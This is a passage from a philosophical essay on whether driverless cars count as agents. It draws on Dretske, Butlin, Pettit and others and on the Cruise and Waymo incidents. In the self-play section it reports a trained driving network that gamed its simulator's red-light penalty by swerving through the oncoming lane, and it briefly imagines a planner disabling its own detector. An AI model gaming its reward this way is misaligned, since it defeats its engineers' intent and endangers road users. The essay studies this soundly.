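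It is less clear whether the weight of 1000 itself directs the car to avoid collisions. It contributes to avoiding them through many behaviours, including slowing, stopping and steering away. But it is only a number that multiplies an estimate, and only its position in the formula connects it with collisions. It seems more natural to say that the cost function as a whole directs the car to avoid collisions, and that the weight determines how strongly.

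The planner minimises an *estimated* chance of collision. This number is an estimate of something outside the car, for the reasons that made the detector's output a representation, and the planner lowers it by choosing among movements of the car. A further worry about the cost function is that the taxi's real goal might be a low number in its own memory, which a faulty detector would achieve perfectly by always reporting an empty road. But the same reasoning would apply to a human driver, who also brakes because of what she believes about the road. The worry would be much more serious if the planner could also choose to switch off the detector, and did so because this lowered the number.

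An observer has to infer a system's goals from its pattern of behaviour, and Pettit's robot shows how much that pattern can establish. For an end-to-end system, behaviour may be most of the available evidence, because the network can output a path without computing a cost for each candidate. But behaviour doesn't always reveal which goals a system has. A taxi that avoids people and a taxi that avoids all upright objects will behave identically on most streets. And when a car does something harmful, its movements may not reveal whether it had the wrong goal or was wrong about its surroundings. For a modular car, the most defensible answer is that the goals lie in the entry and the cost function, together with the planner that uses them, and that behaviour is our evidence for those goals. Two well-documented failures show why it helps to examine a car's internal workings.

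### The Cruise car that pulled over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a woman, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from a law firm and one from an engineering firm.

The woman was crossing against the signal. She had passed in front of the taxi when oncoming traffic forced her to stop in the next lane, where a human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour. The taxi's software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it didn't account for the possibility of one. About a second after the Nissan hit her, the software lost track of her, and it detected her only intermittently after that. She entered the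 taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi reached her. The engineers calculated that braking at that moment would have avoided hitting her, although Cruise said publicly that the taxi "unavoidably" struck her. The software sent its first braking command about half a second after she entered the lane, and the taxi hit her at 18.6 miles an hour.

The software then registered the collision as an impact from the side. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company had designed its cars to minimise safety risks and other disruption after a collision. In many cases they would pull over out of traffic and in others they would stay put, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Here the software selected pulling over, partly because an error in the map meant it failed to recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane. The taxi set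 off again a twentieth of a second after stopping, before any of Cruise's remote staff had connected to it, and dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

The taxi was pulling over in response to a side impact that hadn't happened, and it could have gone on for as much as 100 feet. It stopped sooner because one of its front wheels was spinning against her leg, faster than the other wheels were turning. According to Luu, who published detailed notes on the law firm's report, the software mistook this for a failed wheel-speed sensor.

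Pulling over makes sense if the taxi was pursuing a goal but represented the collision wrongly. If the impact really had come from the side, with nobody under the car and a free lane further over, leaving the traffic would have been a reasonable way to reduce risk. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars, changed the part that classifies collisions, and reported that with the new version the taxi would have stayed where it was. This remedy fits a wrong representation better than indifference to the woman or a broken planner, either of which someone who watched only the taxi's movements might have inferred.

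Koopman does not think one wrong label is a sufficient explanation. The software intermittently classified the woman as a pedestrian until 0.3 seconds before the taxi hit her. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have needed approval from remote staff before it moved again. The cost example suggests why this criticism is fair. The planner could not account for the possibility that someone was under the car, because earlier stages had already discarded it. If the software had kept even a 5% probability of this, a weight of 1000 would have added 50 to the cost of moving, much more than the cost of blocking a lane for a few seconds.

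A car can also detect a hazard correctly and respond badly. In May 2026, Waymo recalled its software because a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane that might be impassable, and slow down without stopping (Waymo, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). A planner that penalized stopping in fast traffic too heavily would behave this way, like the taxi with a weight of 100, which slows for a person but never stops. If that was the cause, a better detector wouldn't help, and the engineers would have to change the penalties or add a constraint.

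### The Waymo cars and the school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign when children are getting on or off. In Texas, drivers must stop and wait until the bus has finished. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for school buses and then drove past while the signals were still on. In one case in Austin, a student was still crossing the street.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the cause. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes registered that it might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and the system, in Waymo's words, "reasoned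 that it should proceed", so the car drove on to get out of the way.

Waymo's explanation has the same form as an explanation of a person's action, and it would be hard to give a useful one in any other form, though Waymo's choice of verb doesn't prove that the car reasons. The car had a rule about stopping for school buses, and at first it did slow or stop. But it also had a rule about not impeding buses. The prediction was wrong, because a bus letting children off isn't waiting for traffic to clear, and the software gave the second rule priority over the first. Someone watching from the pavement couldn't tell this car from one that had no rule about school buses and just hesitated near large yellow vehicles.

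Waymo could have fixed either the prediction or the ranking. The remedy it described changed the ranking, so the car no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying still for a school bus with its signals on. This fix is more robust because it should work even when the car wrongly registers that it is blocking someone. Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, in December. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

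Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported in late January that the Austin school district had documented 23 violations, some of them after the update. Schools in Atlanta had recorded nine since May 2025. The Atlanta count begins before the software release that Waymo blamed, so the conflict between the two rules may never have been the only cause. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, reported that Waymo and the Austin district had met in December to review data on the buses' "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests that recognising the signals was at least part of the difficulty.

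An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause from the one in the recall. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo taxi in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. It sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers passed the same bus. The new ranking could not have helped, because staying still takes priority only if the signals are on, and the taxi had just been told they weren't. The wrong representation came from a person, but it affected the car's behaviour in the same way as a wrong detector reading.

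On 9 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had fixed the problem. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA said most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy, and it intends to determine what caused them. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

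## Whether the car must have learned its goals

Waymo's explanation of why its cars drove past school buses refers only to a prediction, two rules and a ranking in the software they were running. The explanation would be just as good whether engineers had written the rules by hand or a network had learned them in training. But the American philosopher Fred Dretske thought that only a system that has learned to respond as it does can act. On his view, if two taxis both slowed for the man at the kerb but only one had learned to do so, only that one could be an agent.

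### Dretske's account

Dretske wanted to explain how the meaning of an internal state can affect behaviour. A fall in temperature triggers a thermostat to turn on the heating, but it doesn't explain why the thermostat turns on the heating rather than, say, the lights. The explanation is that someone wired it to turn on the heating. Dretske called the wiring a structuring cause, and he thought explanations of actions cite structuring causes.

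In an animal, learning can do the wiring. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the three conditions that an output must meet, on Dretske's account, to be an action:

1. Some internal state of the system correlates with a feature of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with that feature.

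Suppose a bird pecks at various things as it explores. Its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. The pellets taste good, so the bird learns to peck whenever it is in that state. If the state were not correlated with red pellets, pecking would not have been rewarded and the bird would not have learned to peck in response to it. So the correlation helps explain why the state now causes pecking. For Dretske, the state thereby comes to represent red pellets, and the pecking is behaviour governed by thought.

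Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, admired this account but doubted that it could determine what a learned state represents. His example is a rat that gets food by pressing a bar when a light is on. After training, an internal state that correlates with the light makes the rat press the bar. But that state also correlates with a closed switch in the wiring, and with the fact that pressing the bar will now produce food. Stich saw no way to tell which of these the state has the function of indicating. A taxi that learned to slow down by losing points in a simulator would raise the same problem. Its state might represent a person near the lane, any small, slow object near the lane, or a situation in which keeping speed loses points.

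Daniel Dennett raised a different objection, which matters more for cars. He asked why learning must establish the link when evolution or design could do it too. An engineer who connects a detector to the taxi's brakes because the detector tracks people establishes the link by design, just as the taste of the pellets established it in the bird through learning. In both cases the link exists because the state tracks something.

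One argument for the learning requirement is that without it, thermostats would be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin calls this simple but unsatisfying. He adds that an agent should perhaps be autonomous in a standard AI textbook's sense of being partly independent of what its designers knew, and then grants Dretske the requirement without fully defending it. The thermostat and the plant do suggest that agency takes more than a useful link between a state and an output, but they don't show that it requires learning. Pettit excludes the sunflower because it copes with so little variation, without saying anything about how it came to turn towards the sun.

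Dretske wrote that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because nothing can be both artificial and a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning in artificial networks a few years earlier. Engineers now routinely build artificial systems that are products of learning.

### Butlin's amendment

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His example is AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, AlexNet assigned probabilities to the categories for each picture, and an algorithm then adjusted its settings to make the correct label more likely next time. Eventually some internal pattern correlated with pictures of pandas and caused the output "panda", and training had preserved this causal link because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it doesn't seem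 to pursue anything. It has a function, but so does a heart, which isn't an agent.

AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the feedback is the correct output for each input, and the system's output has no effect on which input comes next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a number, called the reward, together with a new situation that depends partly on what the system did. To do well, the system has to learn to reach situations from which it can get more reward.

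Butlin builds this difference into his definition of an agent, which he calls the instrumental view. On this view, an entity is an agent if and only if it has come to fit some of its outputs to its inputs through a process that involves learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. A process is sensitive to instrumental value if information about how outputs lead to later inputs influences it, and if it functions to promote a certain kind of feedback over a whole episode, such as a taxi ride.

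One method that meets this definition, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, the system calculates how far off the estimate was:

R + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the best action available there. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The result is called the temporal-difference error.

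Suppose the taxi has to leave a busy road at an exit half a mile ahead. Moving into the exit lane early puts it behind a slow lorry, which costs it a reward of −1. But from the exit lane it can expect a reward of 10, because it will reach the exit without having to force its way in. With γ at 0.9 and a current estimate of 0 for changing lanes early, the error is:

−1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 8

These numbers are also invented. A positive error means the action turned out better than estimated, so the system raises the estimate. If it closes half the gap each time and nothing else changes, the estimate goes from 0 to 4, then 6, then 7, and approaches 8. A system that learned only from the immediate reward of −1 would have learned to avoid the exit lane.

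Credit then spreads to earlier actions. Suppose that just before changing lanes, the taxi eased off to let a gap open beside it. Easing off earned no reward and has an estimate of 0. Once the estimate for the lane change has reached 8, the error for easing off is 0.9 × 8, or 7.2, so the system learns to ease off as well. The taxi comes to do this because of what it leads to, without anyone supplying it as the correct answer, and this is what Butlin means by instrumental behaviour.

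Other kinds of reinforcement learning also qualify. Some systems learn a model of what each action leads to, then use it to search for the best sequence of actions. Butlin's later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), argues that these systems are capable of something we can reasonably call acting for reasons. In his view, a system that only learns which of several slot machines pays best is generally not an agent, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next.

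Engineers often stop a system's learning once it performs well enough, then run it with fixed settings. Butlin holds that such a system is still an agent, because its outputs still result from the right kind of process. For the same reason, he thinks a reinforcement learner becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does.

### Three taxis that drive alike

Suppose three taxis would all slow for the man at the kerb and change lanes early for the exit. The first column of the table shows how each taxi came to have these dispositions, and the other columns show the verdicts that seem to follow from each account. The verdicts in the Pettit column depend on the assumption that each taxi, as it is now organised, really has goals and representations. On Pettit's view, only this present organisation matters.

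| Origin of the taxi's dispositions | Dretske | Butlin | Pettit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers wrote the planner and its model of traffic | not an agent | not an agent | agent |
| A network learned to match recordings of human drivers | agent | not an agent | agent |
| A network learned from rewards, then engineers froze it | agent | agent | agent |

A hand-designed planner may still use a detector that learned to recognise people. That wouldn't satisfy Dretske, because engineers connected the detector's output to the brakes, rather than the car learning that connection.

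Butlin's verdict on the planner is hard to accept. The planner in the earlier example needed figures for how likely a collision was if the taxi kept its speed or slowed. Butlin would count the taxi as an agent if it had learned these figures from its own experience and used them to look several steps ahead, but not if engineers had typed in the same figures. Yet both taxis would run the same calculation and slow for the same man. When he discusses planning, Butlin says clearly that it is not enough without learning, although his conclusion says that an agent's dispositions must come from "learning or reasoning" that is sensitive to instrumental value, which might seem to include the planner.

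His reason is that planners have little autonomy. The engineers' knowledge does explain much of the planner's success, but no engineer knew that this man would stop at this kerb, and the planner still has to compute how to respond to him. Dennett's objection seems unanswered to me for cases like this one, where the designed system compares consequences in more detail than many learned systems do.

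### The mimic and the swampman

Engineers could record what the reinforcement learner does in millions of situations and train a second network, by supervised learning, to match the records. Butlin considers a mimic of this kind and denies that it is an agent, however exactly it reproduces the original's behaviour. The original changes lanes early because its learning was sensitive to the consequences of doing so. The mimic's learning was sensitive only to whether its outputs matched the records, so the benefits of changing lanes early affected it only through the data.

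The way companies install software makes this distinction awkward. A company can train one network in a data centre and put copies of it in thousands of taxis, none of which has learned anything itself. Butlin says that his claims are about particular implementations, not algorithms, so his account can count any of these taxis as agents only if copying can pass a history of learning from one machine to another. He could reply that a copied file preserves the settings that rewards selected, much as offspring inherit genes, whereas the mimic has new settings that happen to give the same outputs. These are different ways of making a copy, but it is much less clear that the difference separates agents from everything else, and it would not help anyone predict what either taxi will do.

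The swampman is a perfect replica of a living adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, and so has no past. Butlin accepts that the swampman would not immediately be an agent. On Pettit's view he would be one from the start, because he is organised exactly as the human is. The equivalent for cars would be a corrupted download that by chance left a taxi with exactly the settings of the trained network.

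If a cardboard figure triggered the state that people normally trigger in the accidental taxi, it would be hard to call the state wrong, since neither training nor a designer gave it the job of detecting people. This is the best argument for a history requirement, and it fits the earlier account of representation, on which a state can be mistaken because of what it is for. But it shows only that the state needs a function. Design can supply one as well as learning can, so the argument gives no reason to exclude the hand-designed planner.

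Butlin would object, because he holds that many processes can give functions to the parts of a system, but that the whole system has a goal only if it developed through feedback about how its outputs affect later rewards. His example is the heart, which has a function but no goal. Yet a taxi's planner differs from a heart because it directs the whole vehicle towards an address and changes its route when a street is closed. Engineers designed it to do this, and if design can give a detector its function, it is difficult to see why it can't give a taxi its goal.

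### Copying human drivers

Imitation learning in driving is usually supervised learning. The inputs are recorded situations, and the correct outputs are whatever the human driver did in them. The method is simple and needs no trial and error on the road, but the system's outputs don't affect its inputs until it starts to drive. A small error can then take it into situations that no human driver in the recordings faced.

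de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, identified a further problem. They imagine training a network on camera images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking extremely well in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light never comes on unless the car is already braking, and the car fails to brake for a pedestrian. A network that can't see the dashboard has to rely on the pedestrian and drives better.

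They cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game that fits this pattern. A network given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator's behaviour better than a network without it. But when the networks drove, the one given the path went little more than half as far as the other and averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38. Researchers still study the problem. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses the same brake light example and analyses the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light.

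Causal confusion supports Butlin's claim that matching correct answers differs from learning what works, but it gives less support to his verdict on imitation learners. A taxi that brakes only when its own brake light is on is not responding to the man at the kerb, so it would also fail Pettit's test in that respect, regardless of its history. An imitation learner that avoided this confusion might be organised much as Pettit requires.

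One remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose also mixes the two kinds of learning. They train a network that can run with any combination of its inputs switched off, then test different combinations on the task and keep the one that earns the most reward over whole episodes. This selection is sensitive to instrumental value, even though the network itself is trained by imitation.

### Learning to drive without human examples

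The clearest case of driving learned from rewards comes from a team at Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a network through self-play, which means interacting with copies of itself. The network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulator called Gigaflow. It gained reward for reaching its goals, avoiding collisions and keeping to its lane, and lost reward for running red lights or stop signs and for jerky driving. It never saw a human drive. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

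The network beat the best previous results on three driving benchmarks, two of which used recorded traffic. In long simulated runs, its cars averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. That figure is not comparable with human crash rates, because every simulated road user was set to put safety first. The study took place entirely in simulation and mostly left out perception, giving the network the positions and speeds of nearby objects directly.

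In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic into one. After 100 million steps of experience, the simulated cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions but couldn't merge across several lanes, and after 100 billion, all of them reliably got through. If Butlin is right, they became agents gradually during this period, rather than at a particular step. The network could also choose a different route because of an obstruction 156 metres ahead, though it had no separate module for planning or search. So it meets Butlin's conditions for minimal agency, but it doesn't carry out the search through a model that he associates with acting for reasons.

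The engineers wrote the rewards, and the network learned how to pursue the goals they had specified. It also received the weights on those rewards as an input, so an engineer could make a finished car more likely to run red lights by changing a number, with no further training. On Butlin's account, a car can count as having learned its goals even if it had no part in setting them.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), which attempts to build on this work, shows how a learned goal can differ from the one the engineers intended. The researchers trained much smaller networks on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to run them in a real car. On one standard set of simulated routes, their networks scored about 30 out of 100, against Gigaflow's 93. The researchers examined 110 cases in which one network ran a red light. Most occurred because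 the researchers' rules and the benchmark's differed on when a car has entered the junction. But in about 16% of the cases, the network exploited a loophole in the simulator's penalty for crossing the stop line on red. The line covered only the car's own lane, so the car drove around it through the oncoming lane.

On the instrumental view, driving round the line is a clear case of action, because the network learned to do it for its effect on later reward. It differs from the brake-light failure because a reinforcement learner may become very good at getting a reward that its engineers specified badly, whereas an imitation learner may copy the right behaviour but connect it to the wrong cause. Someone who agrees with Pettit that only a system's present organisation makes it an agent can still use its training history as evidence of that organisation.

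### Systems trained both ways

Many recent systems combine the two methods, partly because a network that has practised only with copies of itself may not drive like people. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn that pure self-play can produce conventions that work well but are incompatible with human ones. They add 30 minutes of human driving to the self-play, about 1/2,500 of what comparable imitation methods use, and reward the network for staying close to that driving as well as for reaching its goals safely. *SPACeR* (2025) instead uses a large model to reward human-like driving during self-play. *SHRED* (2026) still uses pure self-play, training cars, cyclists and pedestrians together without human examples.

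Butlin doesn't say whether mixed training produces an agent, but his account implies an answer. He holds that systems become agents gradually, so a taxi that first imitates people and then learns from rewards should become an agent during the reward stage, to the extent that this stage explains what it does. He also holds that not everything an agent does is an action. So one might think that this taxi acts when it changes lanes early, which it learned from rewards, but not when it slows for the man, which it copied from human drivers and never had to change.

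Slowing for the man can still be an action even though it began as imitation. If the reward stage included people standing at kerbs, the habit survived partly because it worked, since training would have weakened it if slowing had led to worse results. Butlin's own account of learning covers features that feedback preserves as well as features that it changes. A habit that the reward stage never tested would still be mere imitation.

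Some training methods are harder to classify. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a network that learns from simulated camera images by self-play, but with a method based on DAgger instead of reinforcement learning. In DAgger, the system drives, and an expert then supplies the correct output for the situations it encountered. The system's outputs therefore affect its later inputs during training. But the feedback consists of correct answers, and the basic method does not measure success over an episode, so on Butlin's view DAgger alone is not enough for agency.

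These are research systems. To judge whether a taxi already carrying passengers is an agent, we would need to know how its maker trained the part that chooses its path. If rewards over whole trips played a substantial role in that training, Butlin and Pettit could agree that the taxi is an agent. They would still disagree about a taxi with a hand-written planner or one that had only copied human drivers. For those taxis, Nyholm's claim depends on Pettit being right that a car's history doesn't matter.

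## Tests for telling an agent from a mere mechanism

If a car's history doesn't matter, only its present organisation can separate it from machines that hardly anyone would call agents. The usual example is a thermostat. A working thermostat heats a cold room to the set temperature, and it seems to meet all three of List and Pettit's conditions. Either a thermostat is a very simple agent, or agency requires more than those conditions.

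Dennett leans towards the first answer. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, report that he regards the thermostat as the simplest artefact one can sensibly describe in terms of beliefs and goals. This position is consistent, but it makes Nyholm's claim less interesting, since basic agency would then put a taxi in the same class as a thermostat. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several finer distinctions, which don't all classify the taxi the same way.

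### Three ways to predict a car at a junction

A driverless taxi is waiting at a junction to turn left across oncoming traffic. Dennett distinguished three "stances" we could take to predict what it will do next.

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what the taxi will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In principle she could predict everything it does, but in practice nobody could follow the currents through billions of transistors to find out when it will pull out. The physical stance works better for questions such as how far the taxi will slide if it brakes on ice.

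From the design stance, she asks what the engineers built the taxi to do and assumes it works. She can predict it will signal before it turns and wait behind the line at a red light. She needs to know something about the design, and her predictions fail if a part breaks.

From the intentional stance, she treats the taxi as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. She assumes that it wants to reach an address on the left without hitting anything and believes a lorry is coming, so she predicts that it will wait for the lorry and then turn. If workmen close the road on the left, she can predict that it will go straight on and find another way round, even if she knows nothing about its software. If a van hides a cyclist from its sensors, she can predict that it may pull out in front of him.

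On Dennett's view, a system has goals if attributing them helps us predict, understand or control what it does. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* uses the same standard for the simplest kind of goal. A table fails it because a table doesn't move, and a pocket calculator fails it because saying that it wants to get its sums right doesn't help us predict its display. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "turn on the heating when the room is too cold" describes it about as simply as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature".

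One worry is that usefulness depends on who is predicting. A pedestrian may need the intentional stance, whereas an engineer with all the software and sensor data could run the program and read off the answer. Dung holds, as he thinks Dennett does, that goals are objective patterns in behaviour, which an observer finds by taking the stance but doesn't create. The engineer's calculation would predict every turn of this trip. It wouldn't show that the taxi would have reached the same address by another road if the left turn had been closed, unless she ran it again with the road closed, and that is just as much a fact about the taxi. (Whether people actually take this stance towards cars is a separate question, which psychologists have studied.)

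### Robustness, puppets and look-up tables

Pettit's conditions also concern how the behaviour comes about. He requires an agent to pursue its goals robustly across situations, including ones that never arise. He also requires that its success not depend on one particular arrangement of internal states.

A self-driving taxi can handle closed streets, slow lorries and people at kerbs, while a thermostat can handle little besides changes in temperature. If someone opens a window, the thermostat can only keep heating. But self-driving cars also fail in some situations, as the Uber car in Tempe did when someone crossed the road away from a crosswalk.

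A taxi with several kinds of sensor can also be robust to failures inside it. If lidar misses the man at the kerb but a camera detects him, the taxi still slows, using different data. A simple thermostat has one sensor, and if that sticks, nothing else in the device can take over. These differences are a matter of degree, but they are large.

Pettit also excludes two systems that might behave just like agents. One is a puppet that somebody controls remotely. If a person in an office steered the taxi for the whole trip, the goals and representations that explained its movements would be that person's. With remote assistance, the taxi still does the driving. The employee in Michigan who wrongly told a Waymo taxi that a school bus had no active signals supplied one representation.

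The other is a look-up table, which stores a response to every possible input. No car could work this way. Suppose a taxi divided its surroundings into just 100 cells and registered only whether each was occupied. The table would need 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰, and a computer filling in a billion rows a second would take about 40 trillion years to finish it.

An end-to-end network with fixed settings may be more than a compressed version of such a table, even though it too gives a set output for each input. The table has a separate row for each scene, whereas a network can use the same internal state to register a nearby vehicle in thousands of scenes, as the probing studies suggest some networks do. An observer on the pavement couldn't tell the two apart, so someone has to look inside to apply Pettit's exclusion.

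### Which explanation fits the behaviour better?

Orseau and colleagues propose a test that needs only the behaviour. They turn Dennett's comparison into a calculation, leaving out the design stance. An observer can describe a system as a device, by stating directly which outputs follow which inputs, or as an agent, by stating a goal that its outputs serve. If both descriptions start with equal odds, Bayes' theorem gives:

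P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the goals the system might have. M_d is the same probability averaged over all the devices it might be.

In an invented example, an observer follows a taxi through six junctions with three exits each, and it always takes the quickest exit for a certain hotel. Beforehand, she thought 100 destinations equally likely, and she expects a taxi to take the best exit 90% of the time. If none of the other destinations fits the route, M_g is 0.01 × 0.9⁶, or 0.0053. The rival description is a device that takes each exit with probability 1/3, so M_d is (1/3)⁶, or 0.0014. The probability that the taxi is an agent is then 0.79, and after 12 such junctions it is above 0.999. Picking out one destination from 100 lowers M_g at the start, but each further turn towards the hotel multiplies M_g by 0.9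 and M_d by only 1/3.

Orseau and colleagues steered a triangle around a small maze containing four coloured balloons. They then calculated whether its path was more likely to come from an agent with one of the balloons as its goal or from a device that responded only to what was in front of it and to its own last move. Such a device could still have any of about 280 trillion different sets of reactions. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. They still favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When it changed course from one balloon to another, the odds favoured a device, unless the calculation allowed for a change of goal. The test would need the same allowance for a self-driving taxi whose passenger enters a new address halfway through the trip.

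The test classified the triangle as a device when it followed the walls, because "turn when there is a wall in front" explains its path more simply than a desire to avoid the walls does. Basic lane-keeping in a driver assistance system could fail the test for the same reason, even though it maintains a condition. A taxi that reaches a different address on every trip would almost certainly pass, because no short list of reactions would get it to all of them.

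A self-driving car would pass this test even if its software were purely reactive. Orseau and colleagues mention a network in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that can play at a high level without searching ahead. Describing the network's mechanism requires listing a vast number of apparently arbitrary settings, but the description "it wants to win" is very short. Pettit's look-up table would also pass, because a table that drove well would be much easier to describe by its destination than row by row.

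### Would it have acted differently?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that the test covers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, but it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing what to do) if their actions influenced the world in a different way.

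Their example is a mouse that can go left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Trying to go right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 for trying to go left. If an experimenter adds ice until the mouse slips three-quarters of the time, those probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will try to go left.

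The formal version pairs each variable in a causal model, such as the mouse's choice or its position, with a "mechanism" that determines how the variable depends on its causes. The choice counts as a decision because its mechanism changes when something further along the causal chain works differently, and would not respond this way if the choice had no effects. The same method separates goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, its choice would no longer depend on how slippery the ice was, so its position was only a means. Kenton and colleagues prove that such experiments correctly identify decisions and goals under several assumptions, including that agents always choose what is best for their goals.

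To test whether a self-driving taxi adapts when its actions have different effects, engineers could weaken its brakes so that it needs twice the distance to stop. A taxi that measured its own deceleration and updated its planner would start braking earlier. A network with fixed settings and no way of sensing the change would brake at the usual point and stop too late. Kenton and colleagues don't generally count a trained policy as an agent once its settings are frozen, but they do count the training process, because it would have produced a different policy if braking had worked differently. Likewise, a thermostat wouldn't adapt if its heater cooled the room instead, but its designers would have designed it differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent.

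Including the creation process makes the test very easy to pass. Even a kettle passes, because its designers would have changed it if water boiled at 60 degrees. Passing is more informative for a network trained on rewards, since the training algorithm would find the new policy without anyone redesigning the network. Robotaxi companies also keep revising their software after the cars are on the road. When Waymo changed its ranking of rules after its cars had passed school buses, the company and its fleet together adapted to the consequences of the cars' actions, but the cars alone had not.

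The car may be able to adapt on its own. When a street is closed, turning left no longer leads to the address, and a taxi that is told of the closure changes its route without retraining. The Gigaflow network changed its driving when engineers gave it different weights for its rewards, although its parameters stayed fixed. Kenton and colleagues could reply that the policy stayed the same and only received a new input. But one could equally say that the closure changed what a left turn does, and that the taxi's rule for this trip changed in response.

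*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a general version of this objection. Kenton and colleagues' method doesn't define what makes something a mechanism instead of an ordinary variable. One can write the same causal model with or without mechanisms, and the mouse is an agent in only one version. The method therefore can't settle whether the agent is the taxi or its training until somebody decides how to describe a closed street. It still seems right on a more modest point, that one can find out what a system is aiming at by changing what its actions lead to and seeing whether it acts differently. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) likewise proposes interventions to distinguish the appearance of goals from mechanisms that actually store and stabilise them.

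### Agency relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a system counts as an agent always depends on choices an observer has already made. The paper starts from four conditions for agency: the system has a boundary, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adapts what it does to pursue that goal. Applying each condition to a real system requires a choice, and the four choices together make up a reference frame.

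Someone assessing a taxi has to decide whether to draw the boundary around the car alone or to include the remote staff and the computers that supply its map. Whether the car is the source of its actions depends on which causes the model includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. The dispute over the closed street is about adaptation. A fixed policy adapts if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if adapting requires giving a different output for the same input.

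Goals are the hardest feature to test for, because anything that produces outputs can be described as having one. A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could be described as wanting the room at 20 degrees, and a rock as wanting to convince everyone that it is a rock. The same problem arises when an observer represents goals mathematically as rewards. If a system's reward is zero whatever it does, every behaviour is optimal, so that reward fits any behaviour. The observer needs some further principle to separate meaningful goals from empty ones.

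Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. A car's speed is also relative to a frame, but measuring it relative to the road for speed limits isn't arbitrary. Someone who wants to know why the taxi in Austin passed the school bus should draw the boundary widely enough to include the employee who gave the wrong answer, while someone testing the taxi's brakes can leave her out. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest it might be chosen by how well it predicts or explains, which is close to Dennett's view. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and offer no formal proof. Still, it shows that people who disagree about whether a taxi is an agent should first check that they mean the same system.

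### Goals that pull against each other

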